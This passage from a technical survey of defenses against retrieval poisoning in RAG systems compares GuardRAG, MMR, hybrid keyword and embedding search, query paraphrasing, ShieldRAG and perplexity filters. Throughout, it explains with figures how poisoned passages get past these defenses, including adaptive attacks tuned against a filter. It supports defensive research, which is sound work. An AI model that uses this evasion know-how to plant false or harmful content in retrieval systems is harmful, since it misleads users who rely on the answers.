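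A longer shortlist should help, because a passage with an average score then ranks further below the top five. Yin and colleagues used 50 clean candidates per query in their tests of ProGRank, and GRADA cut the answer attack success rate on HotpotQA from 88.2% to 5.5%.

### GuardRAG removes the tightest group

MMR keeps one member of a group of similar passages, while GuardRAG deletes the whole group. After removing near-duplicates from the top ten, it measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbor. It sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between consecutive values and uses the middle of the gap as the cutoff for grouping passages. If the cutoff exceeds a fixed maximum, GuardRAG forms no groups. It then removes the group of three or more passages with the highest value of

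similarity to the query × log(size + 1) / average distance from the group's center

One of Jiao and colleagues' examples concerns an award that the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel won in 1992. Five poisoned passages called it "World's Best Defender" and had nearest-neighbor distances between 0.32 and 0.36. The other five passages had distances of at least 0.61. The cutoff was 0.49, so the poisoned passages formed a group by themselves and GuardRAG removed them.

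The table shows results for five black-box PoisonedRAG passages per question, with Llama 2 13B writing the answers.

| Benchmark | Answer attack success, no defense | GuardRAG | Poisoned passages removed | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 6% | 100% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 2% | 100% | 6% |
| MS MARCO | 87% | 8% | 95% | 10% |

Jiao and colleagues don't test deduplication alone, but grouping seems to account for most of the drop in attack success. In a HotpotQA test with three poisoned passages and only five candidates, grouping without deduplication lowered attack success from 76% to 8%. The full system, with ten candidates, lowered it to 3% and raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 86%.

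Honest passages that agree can look like a coordinated attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to unpoisoned results, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% without the paraphrases. In another example, five poisoned passages placed the town of Macungie, Pennsylvania, in Montgomery County, and four honest ones placed it in Lehigh County. All nine passages had distances below the largest gap, so GuardRAG grouped them together and deleted them, leaving only an apartment listing. The language model still answered correctly, presumably from its training.

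An attacker can also use only one or two passages, which cannot form a group of three by themselves. Jiao and colleagues list this as a limitation. When the attacker split five passages into dissimilar groups of three and two, GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. It removes only one group per query, so the two sets must usually have merged. In a stronger adaptive attack, the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that best avoided forming a group. GuardRAG removed 72% of these poisoned passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defense.

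### Poison with varied wording

*Divide and Doubt* spreads its poison across dissimilar passages without feedback from the defense. A language model writes four passages that support the same false answer in different styles and with different supporting context. A fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer without naming it. The attack rewrites passages that share too much wording, as measured by ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common.

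The researchers tested it against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, two defenses that filter out clusters of similar passages and then have a language model check the remaining evidence. The table shows results on HotpotQA with five poisoned passages per question, averaged over three language models. The similarity column gives the average similarity between poisoned passages for the same question, measured with Contriever.

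| Attack | Similarity | Attack success, TrustRAG | Attack success, SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.90 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0.70 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| *Divide and Doubt*, black-box | 0.71 | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| *Divide and Doubt*, white-box | 0.66 | 36.3% | 38.0% |

The defenses still stop most attacks, but over ten times as many get through. Shared wording seems to matter more than distance between embeddings, and the filter in both defenses also looks for repeated phrases. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because white-box PoisonedRAG passages are as far apart as the new attack's black-box passages and almost always fail. When the researchers removed the attack's limits on shared wording, the proportion of retrieved poisoned passages that survived the filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%. Attack success against the two defenses fell from 43.6%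 to 26.5%, while success without a defense stayed above 90%.

MMR should do little against such passages. If the three poisoned passages in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.71 instead of 0.95, the second would score 0.41 in round 2, ahead of the best unpoisoned passage at 0.38. The third would be selected in round 3 in the same way, so the attacker would keep all three places. The study did not test MMR, GRADA or GuardRAG.

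*Factual Yet One-Sided* points out that, for questions with opposing sides, limiting similar text doesn't limit how many passages from one side appear, because those passages can use different arguments and wording. It argues for balancing the sides explicitly. For a factual question, though, the honest passages also agree with each other, and balancing them against the poisoned ones would reserve places for the false answer.

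## Does combining keyword search with embeddings, or several embedding models, stop poisoning?

Hybrid search ranks passages by embeddings and by BM25 keyword scores, then merges the two rankings. An operator can also merge the rankings of several embedding models. Garbled passages crafted against one embedding model usually fail under another scoring method, and in one test hybrid search blocked every attack that ignored keywords. But attackers who target both rankings still get their passages retrieved, and the simplest way to target both is to copy the user's question into the passage.

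### Why poison often fails on another model

Two encoders trained separately give the same text unrelated coordinates. The coordinates mean nothing by themselves, since rotating all of a model's vectors together would leave every dot product unchanged. Both models still place a question near text that answers it, because both were trained on such pairs. But a garbled passage lies near a query only because the optimizer found tokens that produce a nearby vector under one model's weights. Under other weights, the same tokens usually produce a vector somewhere else.

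Zhong and colleagues found that their passages succeeded for fewer than 0.5% of queries on a closely related model, such as Contriever-ms for passages crafted against Contriever, and for none on models from other families. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* also tests how well three attacks transfer to other models. Each attack used 50 passages crafted against the retriever GTR-base on NFCorpus, and the table gives the top-20 hit rates on that model and three others. Vec2Text is a trained model that turns vectors back into text. DIGA, the paper's own attack, uses a genetic algorithm to build passages from words that are distinctive in the collection.

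| Attack | GTR-base | ANCE | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vec2Text | 38.7% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| DIGA | 44.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

HotFlip was the strongest attack on the retriever it targeted but didn't work on others. DIGA's passages got a few hits under BM25 because they contain some of the queries' important words.

Attacks transfer better between models with a common ancestor. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE passages sometimes transferred between the two Contrievers, between the two MPNet models, and between E5 and Arctic, whose training started from E5. Attacks on a wide range of queries transferred less well.

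Attacks on a single known query can transfer between models much better. Chang and colleagues tested their short triggers on eight embedding models using FiQA. Triggers made with the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model, but those made with OpenAI's model did so for an average of 74% of queries across the eight models, and for more than 60% on every model except Contriever. *Joint-GCG* (2025) also reports strong transfer between Contriever and BGE, especially from BGE to Contriever. A passage aimed at one question can include words related to that question, and most models have learned those relations. This probably explains why such passages transfer while garbled passages aimed at many queries do not.

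### Retrievers that keep words separate

ColBERT is a dense retriever that stores one vector for every token instead of one per passage. Its score is

score(q, p) = Σ over query tokens i of [ max over passage tokens j of qᵢ · pⱼ ]

so each query token counts only its best match in the passage. Changing one passage token affects only the query tokens that it matches best, which leaves the attacker less to gain from each edit. Zhong and colleagues attacked ColBERT directly on Natural Questions, using its own gradients. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 11.5% of queries, and fifty passages of 250 tokens did so for 20.1%. ColBERT was therefore harder to poison than Contriever, though about as vulnerable as DPR. Fluent poison does better. Qian's passages, written against Contriever, reached the top ten for 61.4% of queries on the newer ColBERTv2.

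Zhong and colleagues found that passages crafted against Contriever never reached BM25's top 20. They then optimized 50 passages against BM25 itself, each aimed at a group of queries, and this also failed. The optimizer produced passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times.

The BM25 formula explains this failure. Apart from the correction for length, a query word that occurs f times in a passage contributes

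weight of the word × f / (f + 1.5)

with a common choice of the constant. One occurrence earns 40% of the highest possible contribution, five earn 77% and fifty earn 97%. Fifty copies of "what" therefore add less than two and a half times as much as one copy, and the weight of such a common word is tiny. An ordinary passage with three rarer words from the query easily scores higher. Since unrelated questions share few words except common ones, a short passage cannot score well for many of them.

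None of this applies to an attacker who knows the question. If a passage contains all ten words of a ten-word question, each word adds to its keyword score, and few legitimate passages contain all ten.

### Two ways to merge rankings

Hybrid systems usually merge the rankings in one of two ways. Weighted mixing adds the scores:

score(q, d) = α × v(q, d) + (1 − α) × b(q, d)

Here v is the embedding score, b is the BM25 score, and α is the weight on v. The two scores have different scales, so the system first rescales each one for every query so that the lowest-scoring candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

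Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only positions. In the form given by *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), a passage's score is

RRF(d) = Σ over rankings r of [ weight of r / (60 + rank of d in r) ]

and a passage that is missing from a ranking gets nothing from it.

In this invented example, a poisoned passage has the best embedding score of five candidates but shares no words with the query. Both rankings have a weight of 1 in the last column.

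| Passage | Cosine | BM25 | Mixed, α = 0.5 | Mixed, α = 0.7 | Rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.90 | no match | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.0164 |
| Honest 1 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.0323 |
| Honest 2 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.0323 |
| Honest 3 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.0313 |
| Honest 4 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.0313 |

If the system returns two passages, equal weights exclude the poisoned one, but an α of 0.7 ranks it second. Rank fusion ranks it last. In general, a passage that ranks first in one list and is absent from the other scores 1/61, and any passage in the top 61 of both lists scores higher. Rank fusion therefore protects well when many unpoisoned passages appear in both lists. If the lists have no passages in common, the poisoned passage ties for first place.

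Long vectors can undermine weighted mixing. Suppose a dot-product retriever gives a poisoned passage 4.3 and the honest ones between 1.5 and 2.0. Rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1 gives the poisoned passage 1 and the honest ones at most 0.18. With α at 0.7, the poisoned passage scores 0.70 without matching any keywords, while an honest passage can reach at most 0.43. Rank fusion avoids this problem because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

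### *Semantic Chameleon*

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) is the most direct test of hybrid search as a defense. The system used an OpenAI embedding model to search the main collection, 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum. Each attack inserted two documents, a "sleeper" and a "trigger". The sleeper discussed a legitimate subject, such as access control, with phrases that placed it near the trigger in embedding space. The trigger started harmlessly and then gave dangerous instructions, such as a setting that switches off authentication. An optimizer changed up to 15% of the tokens to raise similarity in a substitute embedding space.

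Thornton counts co-retrieval when both documents appear in the results for the target query. Overall success also requires stealth, meaning the documents appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

| Collection and search method | Attack aimed at | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum, embeddings only | embeddings | 38% (19 of 50) | 6% (3 of 50) |
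| Security forum, hybrid | embeddings | 0% (0 of 50) | 0% |
| Security forum, 2,000-document sample, hybrid | embeddings and keywords | 100% (25 of 25) | 20% to 44% |
| Wikipedia, 2,000-document sample, embeddings only | embeddings | 100% (25 of 25) | 0% |
| Wikipedia, 2,000-document sample, hybrid | embeddings | 100% (25 of 25) | 0% |

Hybrid search stopped all 50 of the original attacks at each of the three weights tested (α of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). The attack still failed in all 25 configurations that added keywords to the documents, with the added words making up 1% to 15% of the text. Depending on the configuration, these were words from the query, terms typical of the subject or random words from the collection.

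An attack that optimized similarity and keyword overlap together did better against hybrid search than the original attack did against embeddings alone. The original attack's co-retrieval rate was 38% against embeddings alone and 0% against hybrid search, while the joint attack reached 100% against hybrid search. Overall success in the same three tests was 6%, 0% and 20–44%. Thornton concludes in the summary that hybrid search still makes attacks much harder, but bases this on comparing the joint attack's overall success (20–44%) with the original attack's co-retrieval rate (38%). Some of the joint attack's advantage may come from the smaller collection it was tested on, a forum sample where the poisoned documents had far fewer competitors. Thornton did not run the original attack on that sample, so the size of this effect is unknown.

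Hybrid search failed more clearly on Wikipedia. Both poisoned documents reached the top five every time, without any optimization for keywords. These attacks count as unsuccessful in the study only because the documents also appeared for 92% to 100% of harmless queries, which an attacker seeking exposure would welcome. BM25 can lower a poisoned document's rank only by moving other passages above it, and a sample of 2,000 encyclopedia articles probably contains few that match a question about bypassing authentication.

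The study offers little support for Thornton's recommendation to set α at 0.5 or lower. The joint attack's overall success rose from 20% at an α of 0.7 to 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3, so giving keywords more weight helped the attacker who used keywords. Co-retrieval was 100% at all three settings.

This small study by one independent researcher shows only that, on one technical collection, adding BM25 kept each attack's two documents from being retrieved together when the attack was tuned to embeddings alone. Even if the 50 attacks were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The 25-attack tests repeat five scenarios with five random seeds each. Co-retrieval also doesn't measure the poison hit rate, which is how often at least one of the two documents reaches the top five. With embeddings alone, that happened in 72% of attacks, nearly twice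 the co-retrieval rate. Thornton does not give this figure for hybrid search, where co-retrieval would have fallen to zero even if BM25 had removed only one document from each pair.

### Copying the question works on both rankings

A copy of the question has nearly the same embedding as the question and contains all its keywords. If it ranks first in both lists, rank fusion gives it 2/61, the highest score possible with equal weights.

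*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* found that merging keyword and vector rankings gave no protection. It tested rank fusion of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from which words occur in the same documents. Each poisoned document consisted of the query followed by an unrelated instruction. With one such document per query, the poison reached the hybrid system's top ten for 100% of queries on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus. With five, the NFCorpus rate was 91.0% for the hybrid, slightly higher than for BM25 alone (87.6%) or latent semantic analysis alone (82.4%).

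The attack can work even when the attacker knows only part of the query. The study took 162 long SciFact queries and gave the attacker a few randomly chosen content words from each. With two words, about a fifth of the query's content words, the attacker's five documents reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. The collections were small, with a few thousand documents, and the vector half of the hybrid was much weaker than a modern retriever. The study also tested BGE-small, a modern embedding model, by itself. Five plain copies of the query reached its top ten every time on both collections.

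Fluent poisoned passages can also rank highly in both keyword and embedding search. Qian's passages still reached the top ten for two thirds of queries against hybrid search with a reranker. Kumar and colleagues therefore call their BM25 result "a threat-model boundary, not a defense result".

Attackers can easily combine an optimized trigger with a copy of the query. In attacks on email assistants, Chang and colleagues put both in one message with the malicious text, and embedding search returned that message in the top five at least 98% of the time. They did not test hybrid search, which they say might mitigate their attack. The copied query would give the message a high BM25 score, so hybrid search seems more likely to stop the version that has the trigger but no copied query.

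### Using several embedding models

An operator could also merge the rankings of two or more embedding models. If a poisoned passage is first in one model's ranking and missing from the other's, rank fusion treats it like the passage without keywords in the example. The models should come from different families, since GASLITE passages sometimes transferred between models in the same family. Each extra model needs its own index and has to encode every query.

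No published study seems to have tested this as a defense against text poisoning. There is better evidence about the matching attack, which optimizes one passage against several models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write poison for known questions. During training, they rewarded it for

average cosine similarity to the question over three embedding models + a BM25-style keyword score

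along with further rewards for producing the false answer and for fluent text. The three embedding models were BGE-small, MiniLM and Contriever. The attacker never sends a query to the target system, and inserts one passage of about 30 words per question.

Hu and colleagues report "near-perfect retrieval rates" on all three embedding models used to train the attack. The rates were about as high on three retrievers not used directly in training: E5, a standard BM25 implementation and an open-source hybrid search engine. When they trained with only one embedding model, the attack worked mainly on systems that used that model. Training with three raised answer attack success on the other retrievers as well.

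One of their passages shows why this works. For a question about which house has the Quaffle, a ball in the Harry Potter books, the passage states three times, in slightly different words, that Slytherin has it. It repeats the question's vocabulary and looks like an answer, so almost any retriever should rank it highly, and adding a second embedding model gives little protection.

Merging several models may help more against an attacker who doesn't know the queries. That attacker needs one text whose vector lies near the middle of many queries in every model's space. Gradient methods are harder to use on models with different vocabularies, because each model splits the text into different tokens. Random trial and error, as in *TROPT*, avoids this difficulty because it uses only the models' scores, which an attacker could add together. How much less successful this would be than attacking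 a single model is an open question.

*FAIRP* (2026), an attack on image search, suggests that a second signal can help when the attacker controls only one. It poisons images in a collection that also contains text, leaving the text unchanged. In one test, the researchers inserted images crafted for one dataset into another. When the system represented entries by their images alone, the attack on the answer succeeded 49% to 69% of the time, depending on the language model. When image and text counted equally, it succeeded 2% to 14% of the time. In text search, however, the attacker writes the words that both BM25 and the embedding models use. *FAIRP* also reports that poisoned images reached the top three only 3% of the time on a different retriever, and attributes this to differences in how models arrange their embeddings.

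### Effect on ordinary search

Unlike most other defenses, hybrid search often improves results on clean data. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) combined BM25 with each of seven dense retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning. When the two sets of scores were rescaled and weighted equally, average nDCG@10 over 12 tasks rose from 0.137 to 0.172 for BGE, from 0.142 to 0.191 for Instructor-L and from 0.183 to 0.231 for SFR-Mistral. Retrievers that were already strong could get worse. The paper recommends adding BM25 only to models that score below about 0.20 on this benchmark.

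Merging two rankings can lower quality on clean data when one is much weaker than the other. In the stress test on SciFact, BM25 alone had a clean nDCG@10 of 0.662 and the old vector method had 0.295. The hybrid scored 0.465, about 30% below BM25 alone. For an operator with a strong dense retriever, BM25 may instead be the ranking that lowers clean quality, and security would then be the only reason to add it.

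Some systems choose α separately for each query. Dynamic weight adaptation, for example, gives more weight to whichever ranking separates its top results more clearly from the rest. A poisoned passage with an unusually high embedding score could widen that separation in the embedding ranking and so increase the weight on the ranking it targets. A fixed weight or rank fusion would not have this weakness.

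## Does rewriting the query break attacks aimed at it?

An attacker can get a passage retrieved by copying the user's question into it, because the wording then matches exactly. An operator can weaken that match by having a language model paraphrase the question and searching with the paraphrase, or with several paraphrases whose results are merged or compared. In tests, paraphrasing removed some poisoned passages from the results, but most stayed, even when the attacker had written them for a single wording. Defenses that search with several different questions protected the answer better, mostly because of what they do after the search.

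### How far the query has to move

In this invented example, an attacker has copied a question into a passage, and the system returns the two passages most similar to the query.

| Passage | Original question | Close paraphrase | Distant rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Honest 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Honest 2 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

For the original question, the poisoned passage scores 0.14 higher than Honest 2. The close paraphrase lowers the poisoned passage's score by 0.06 and Honest 2's by only 0.01, so the poisoned passage still leads by 0.09. With the distant rewrite, the poisoned passage loses 0.15 more than Honest 2 does and drops to third place.

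In general, a rewrite changes the lead to

new lead = m − (q − q′) · (p − h)

where m is the old lead, q and q′ are the vectors of the original and rewritten questions, and p and h are those of the poisoned and honest passages. The product cannot exceed |q − q′| × |p − h|, so a small move cannot overcome a large lead. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the two questions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the two passages have a similarity of 0.75. The distances are then about 0.32 and 0.71, and the rewrite can remove a lead of at most 0.22. To remove that much, it would have to move the query in exactly the right direction, and the paraphrasing model doesn't know which direction that is.

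Retrievers that handle paraphrases well weaken this defense. Developers want a retriever to return the same passages however users phrase a question, so they train it to give different phrasings similar vectors. If the two questions had a similarity of 0.99, the rewrite could remove a lead of at most 0.10, which is less than the 0.14 in the example. *RAGPart & RAGMask* mentions such retrievers as one reason paraphrasing fails. Long vectors also help the attacker. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's example with Contriever-ms, a rewrite would have to cut the poisoned passage's score by more than half to push it out of first place.

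Merging the results of several searches can bring the poisoned passage back. If the system in the example combines all three rankings by rank fusion, that passage narrowly takes first place, because it ranks first for two of the three wordings. Keeping only passages that every search returned would remove it, but would leave only Honest 1.

### Finding pages the attacker did not edit

Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of defending a search system with extra queries in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*. They reasoned that most facts appear in several places in a large collection and that an attacker will seldom alter them all. If someone has changed Barack Obama's birthplace on his Wikipedia page, a differently worded question may lead to his mother's page, which still has the right answer.

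For each question, GPT-3 wrote about ten "wildly diverse" questions meant to have the same answer. The system retrieved 100 passages for each question and counted how many contained its predicted answer. If more than five passages contained the predicted answer to the original question, the system kept that answer. Otherwise it took a majority vote among the new questions' answers that passed the same check.

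The attack replaced the correct answer with another name, date or number throughout 1 to 100 Wikipedia pages per question. The table shows the share of correct answers from Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that used DPR for retrieval. It covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the poisoned pages.

| Method | Natural Questions, 1 page | 10 pages | 100 pages | TriviaQA, 1 page | 10 pages | 100 pages |
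|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50.1% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 87.0% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Passages from one random rewrite | 46.9% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 79.4% | 42.7% | 28.9% |
| Answer check, original passages | 65.3% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 89.7% | 60.6% | 19.2% |
| Answer check, new passages | 63.9% | 18.5% | 9.1% | 90.8% | 62.8% | 33.2% |

With one poisoned page, the new searches added almost nothing, because counting how often an answer appeared worked about as well on the original passages. The new searches helped more under the heaviest poisoning, where they account for 14 of the 19.4 points gained on TriviaQA.

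That gain depends on the generous assumption that pages found only by a rewritten query are clean, since Weller and colleagues poisoned only pages that the original question had retrieved. They also didn't tune the poison to a question's wording, so their results don't show whether paraphrasing a question defeats a passage built for that question.

### Paraphrasing a question the attacker knew

Zou and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing the question stops the attack. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each target question, while the five poisoned passages still targeted the original. For example, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" could become "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" The system searched with each paraphrase and answered the paraphrased question.

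| Benchmark and attack | Poisoned share of top 5, original | Paraphrased | Answer attack success, original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, black-box | 96% | 83% | 97% | 87% |
| Natural Questions, white-box | 100% | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| MS MARCO, black-box | 89% | 70% | 91% | 79% |
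| MS MARCO, white-box | 94% | 80% | 90% | 81% |

Even in the defense's best result, poisoned passages kept 70% of the places, so the poison hit rate was at least that high. On HotpotQA, all five passages the language model read were still poisoned after paraphrasing, yet attack success fell by 6 to 8 points, apparently because the model responded differently to the new wording of the question.

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the white-box passages fell fewer places after the query was rewritten than the passages with a copied question did. This happened even though an optimizer had tuned the white-box passages to one query vector, probably because the tuning had also given them a larger lead over the legitimate passages.

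Other attacks on known questions also survived paraphrasing. When Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, paraphrasing the question lowered the answer-level attack success rate of Hu and colleagues' fluent passages from 88% to 81%. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that search images and text together. False image captions written for the exact wording of each query remained highly effective when users paraphrased the query.

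Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, also measured how far paraphrasing moved the query. They planted 85 pieces of insecure code, each written for a programming task that a user might request, among 12,053 harmless entries. Paraphrasing the requests lowered the average similarity between a request and its poisoned code from 0.772 to 0.724. All 85 pieces still reached the top three after reranking, and successful attacks fell only from 79 to 78. The poisoned code may have had little competition, because the collection seems to have contained the insecure version of each function but not the safe original.

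### Poison written for many wordings

An attacker can prepare for paraphrases by optimizing a passage against many questions at once, as topic attacks already do. The attack by Nie and colleagues, designed to withstand chunking and reranking, also averages its objective over several variants of the query.

In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 100 poisoned passages to attack 500 known questions. Like Zhong and colleagues, they optimized one passage for each group of similar questions, but they kept the groups about equal in size. The retriever was Contriever, which scored passages by dot product. They then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase all the questions.

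*MIRAGE* (2025) assumes that the attacker doesn't know the user's question. A language model writes questions about the targeted fact in the style of six kinds of user, such as a novice, a critic and an expert. The attack incorporates one question from each kind of user into a single false document, then revises the document to make it more similar to these questions on average and more likely to mislead a language model. The test used questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much newer retriever than Contriever.

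These are the top-5 poison hit rates. The last two rows are older attacks that the *MIRAGE* study adapted for comparison.

| Attack and benchmark | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| UniC-RAG, Natural Questions | 94.2% | 90.0% |
| UniC-RAG, HotpotQA | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| UniC-RAG, MS MARCO | 84.4% | 68.8% |
| UniC-RAG, Wikipedia | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| MIRAGE, BioASQ | 75.7% | 74.3% |
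| PoisonedRAG, black-box, BioASQ | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| Method of Zhong and colleagues, BioASQ | 66.0% | 63.7% |

Geng and colleagues explain that their passages usually still work after paraphrasing because they target the question's meaning, which a useful paraphrase has to keep. The exception is MS MARCO, where the hit rate fell by almost 16 points. Paraphrasing also removed the most PoisonedRAG passages on that benchmark. The hit rates there were the lowest before paraphrasing, so the poisoned passages probably outranked the other passages by smaller margins.

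The BioASQ results are weaker evidence against paraphrasing than they appear, because all the attacks in *MIRAGE* worked from the invented questions and never saw the real one. Paraphrasing the real question only replaced one unfamiliar wording with another, so there was no exact match to break. The small changes show that these passages do not need an exact match.

### A second search for each candidate answer

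Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, use rewriting to check the answers that the first search suggests. Their system works in several steps:

1. It retrieves five documents and discards any whose keyword overlap with the question is unusually low or high.
2. A language model answers the question from each remaining document separately.
3. For each candidate answer, the model combines the question and the answer into a new query. The system searches again, leaving out the documents that produced the candidates.
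4. The model extracts well-supported information from the new documents, writes down what it already knows about the subject, and answers from both.

For example, if a poisoned document says the San Jose Sharks play their home games at Levi's Stadium, the second search looks for evidence about that claim. In one such case, it returned another poisoned document but also an unpoisoned one that named the SAP Center, and the system answered correctly.

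The researchers tested 100 questions from each benchmark with Contriever, Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture of three attacks. With five poisoned documents per question on Natural Questions, an undefended system answered 30% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 64%. ShieldRAG answered 77% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 5%.

One experiment tested the value of query diversification by replacing the separate candidate answers with one answer drawn from all the documents together, then searching again with a single query. Accuracy fell from 77% to 60%, and the success rate of attacks on the answer rose from 5% to 22%. The documents were also no longer read separately, so losing the extra queries may not explain the whole difference.

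Searching with the new queries again returned at least one poisoned document for 58% of questions, and for 96% when the system did not exclude documents it had already used. Wei and colleagues suggest that the new queries lie close to the original one. A query built from a false answer may lie even closer to the poisoned documents, since they contain that answer. The exclusion also doesn't cover documents that the keyword filter rejected in the first round, so they can return in the second.

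Most of ShieldRAG's protection therefore comes from how it handles the evidence. Accuracy fell to 62% without the step that extracts supported information, and to 68% without the model's own knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the same questions correctly without retrieval, slightly better than the full ShieldRAG system under heavy poisoning. Retrieval helped on the clean collection, where ShieldRAG scored 87%.

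In an adaptive attack on HotpotQA, GPT-4o rewrote the poisoned documents to pass the keyword filter. With up to ten rewrites per question, the share of questions with poisoned documents in the second search rose from 56% to 65%, and answer attack success rose from 20% to 27%. The attacker did not optimize for the second-round queries, but doing so may not be hard, because the attacker chooses the false answer those queries will contain.

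### Extra searches and changed questions

Replacing a question with one paraphrase takes one short call to a language model and no additional search. Weller and colleagues' method needs one call to write the ten questions, then ten more searches and up to ten more runs of the answering model, each on 100 passages. They estimate that the call costs about $0.0002 and consider the searches negligible, so most of the added computation comes from the extra runs. ShieldRAG makes nine model calls per question on average instead of one. On Natural Questions, it increased the time to answer 100 questions from 43 to 208 seconds.

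Rewriting can also change what the question means. For "In which year did Picasso die?", GPT-3's rewrites included "How old was Picasso when he died?" and "What was Picasso's cause of death?", which have different answers. Weller and colleagues found that when the model read the original passages but answered a randomly chosen rewrite, its accuracy with one poisoned page fell from 50.1% to 29.6% on Natural Questions and from 87.0% to 53.0% on TriviaQA. They therefore searched with the rewrites but had the model answer the original question.

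That prevents the model from answering the wrong question, but the search can still return passages about the wrong thing. A rewrite has to move the query a long way to overcome a poisoned passage's large lead, but the further it moves the query, the more likely it is to change the query's meaning. ShieldRAG's effect on clean data varied with the retriever. When Mistral Nemo answered Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% with Contriever but fell from 79% to 70% with Contriever-ms.

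## What can retrieval-stage defenses do against fluent poisoned passages?

Retrieval-stage defenses can remove most garbled poisoned passages and, in some tests, most fluent ones that promote an unrelated message. A relevant passage with a false statement is much harder to exclude, and doing so requires information beyond relevance. Paraphrasing the query barely changes the passage's rank, because the passage does discuss the question. Every defense that looks for something odd about a passage has similar trouble, because a well-written false answer may have nothing odd about it.

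### Garbled text, tuned text and false answers

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The table shows three kinds of passage that an attacker might insert, with invented examples.

| Poison | Example | Why it ranks highly |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | "capitol seine 1789 whichcity franc lyon is" | An optimizer found tokens whose vector lies near the query's |
| Tuned text | "Like the capital of France, our watches never go out of style." | Fluent wording moves an unrelated message closer to the query |
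| False answer | "The capital of France is Berlin." | The passage is about the question |

Real attacks can mix these. Qian's SilentRetrieval, for example, tunes a genuine passage and then adds a false answer to it.

### What perplexity measures

Filters for garbled text usually rely on perplexity. A language model reads the passage from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a passage of n words,

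perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(word | earlier words) )

If a language model assigns four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each word were one of ten equally likely options. If a random token with a probability of 0.00002 replaces the third word, the perplexity rises to 100. An operator can compute perplexity once, when a passage enters the collection, and reject any passage above a threshold.

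*RAGPart & RAGMask* gives average perplexities under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On Natural Questions, clean text averaged 143, documents with a copied query 119, and paraphrases by AdvRAGgen, the attack with a trained language model, 74. HotFlip's figures depend on the retriever it targeted:

| Attack | Contriever | ANCE | Multilingual E5 | GTE Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 989 | 5,726 | 113 | 224 |
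| HotFlip, scattered | 1,827 | 12,021 | 392 | 447 |

A perplexity filter can easily distinguish HotFlip's passages for Contriever and ANCE from clean text. Copied queries and AdvRAGgen's paraphrases are more predictable than clean text, so a perplexity threshold low enough to reject them would probably reject many of the clean passages too.

HotFlip's passages for Multilingual E5 would also pass, but most failed as attacks. They reached the results for 18% of queries, compared with 87% for Contriever. The optimizer had only 30 steps, so it may not have changed enough of the text to fool the retriever or to look strange.

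These perplexities are only averages, and a filter's usefulness also depends on how widely perplexity varies. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measures how much the perplexities of poisoned and clean passages overlap for DEJA, a newer attack with fluent passages. It reports AUC, the probability that a random poisoned passage has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.548 on Natural Questions and 0.760 on HotpotQA. On FiQA it was 0.197, because the poisoned passages had a lower average perplexity (11.4) than the clean financial texts (20.1). A filter for FiQA could instead reject text with unusually low perplexity, but it would also remove some of the best-written clean passages.

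### Hiding a trigger in the average

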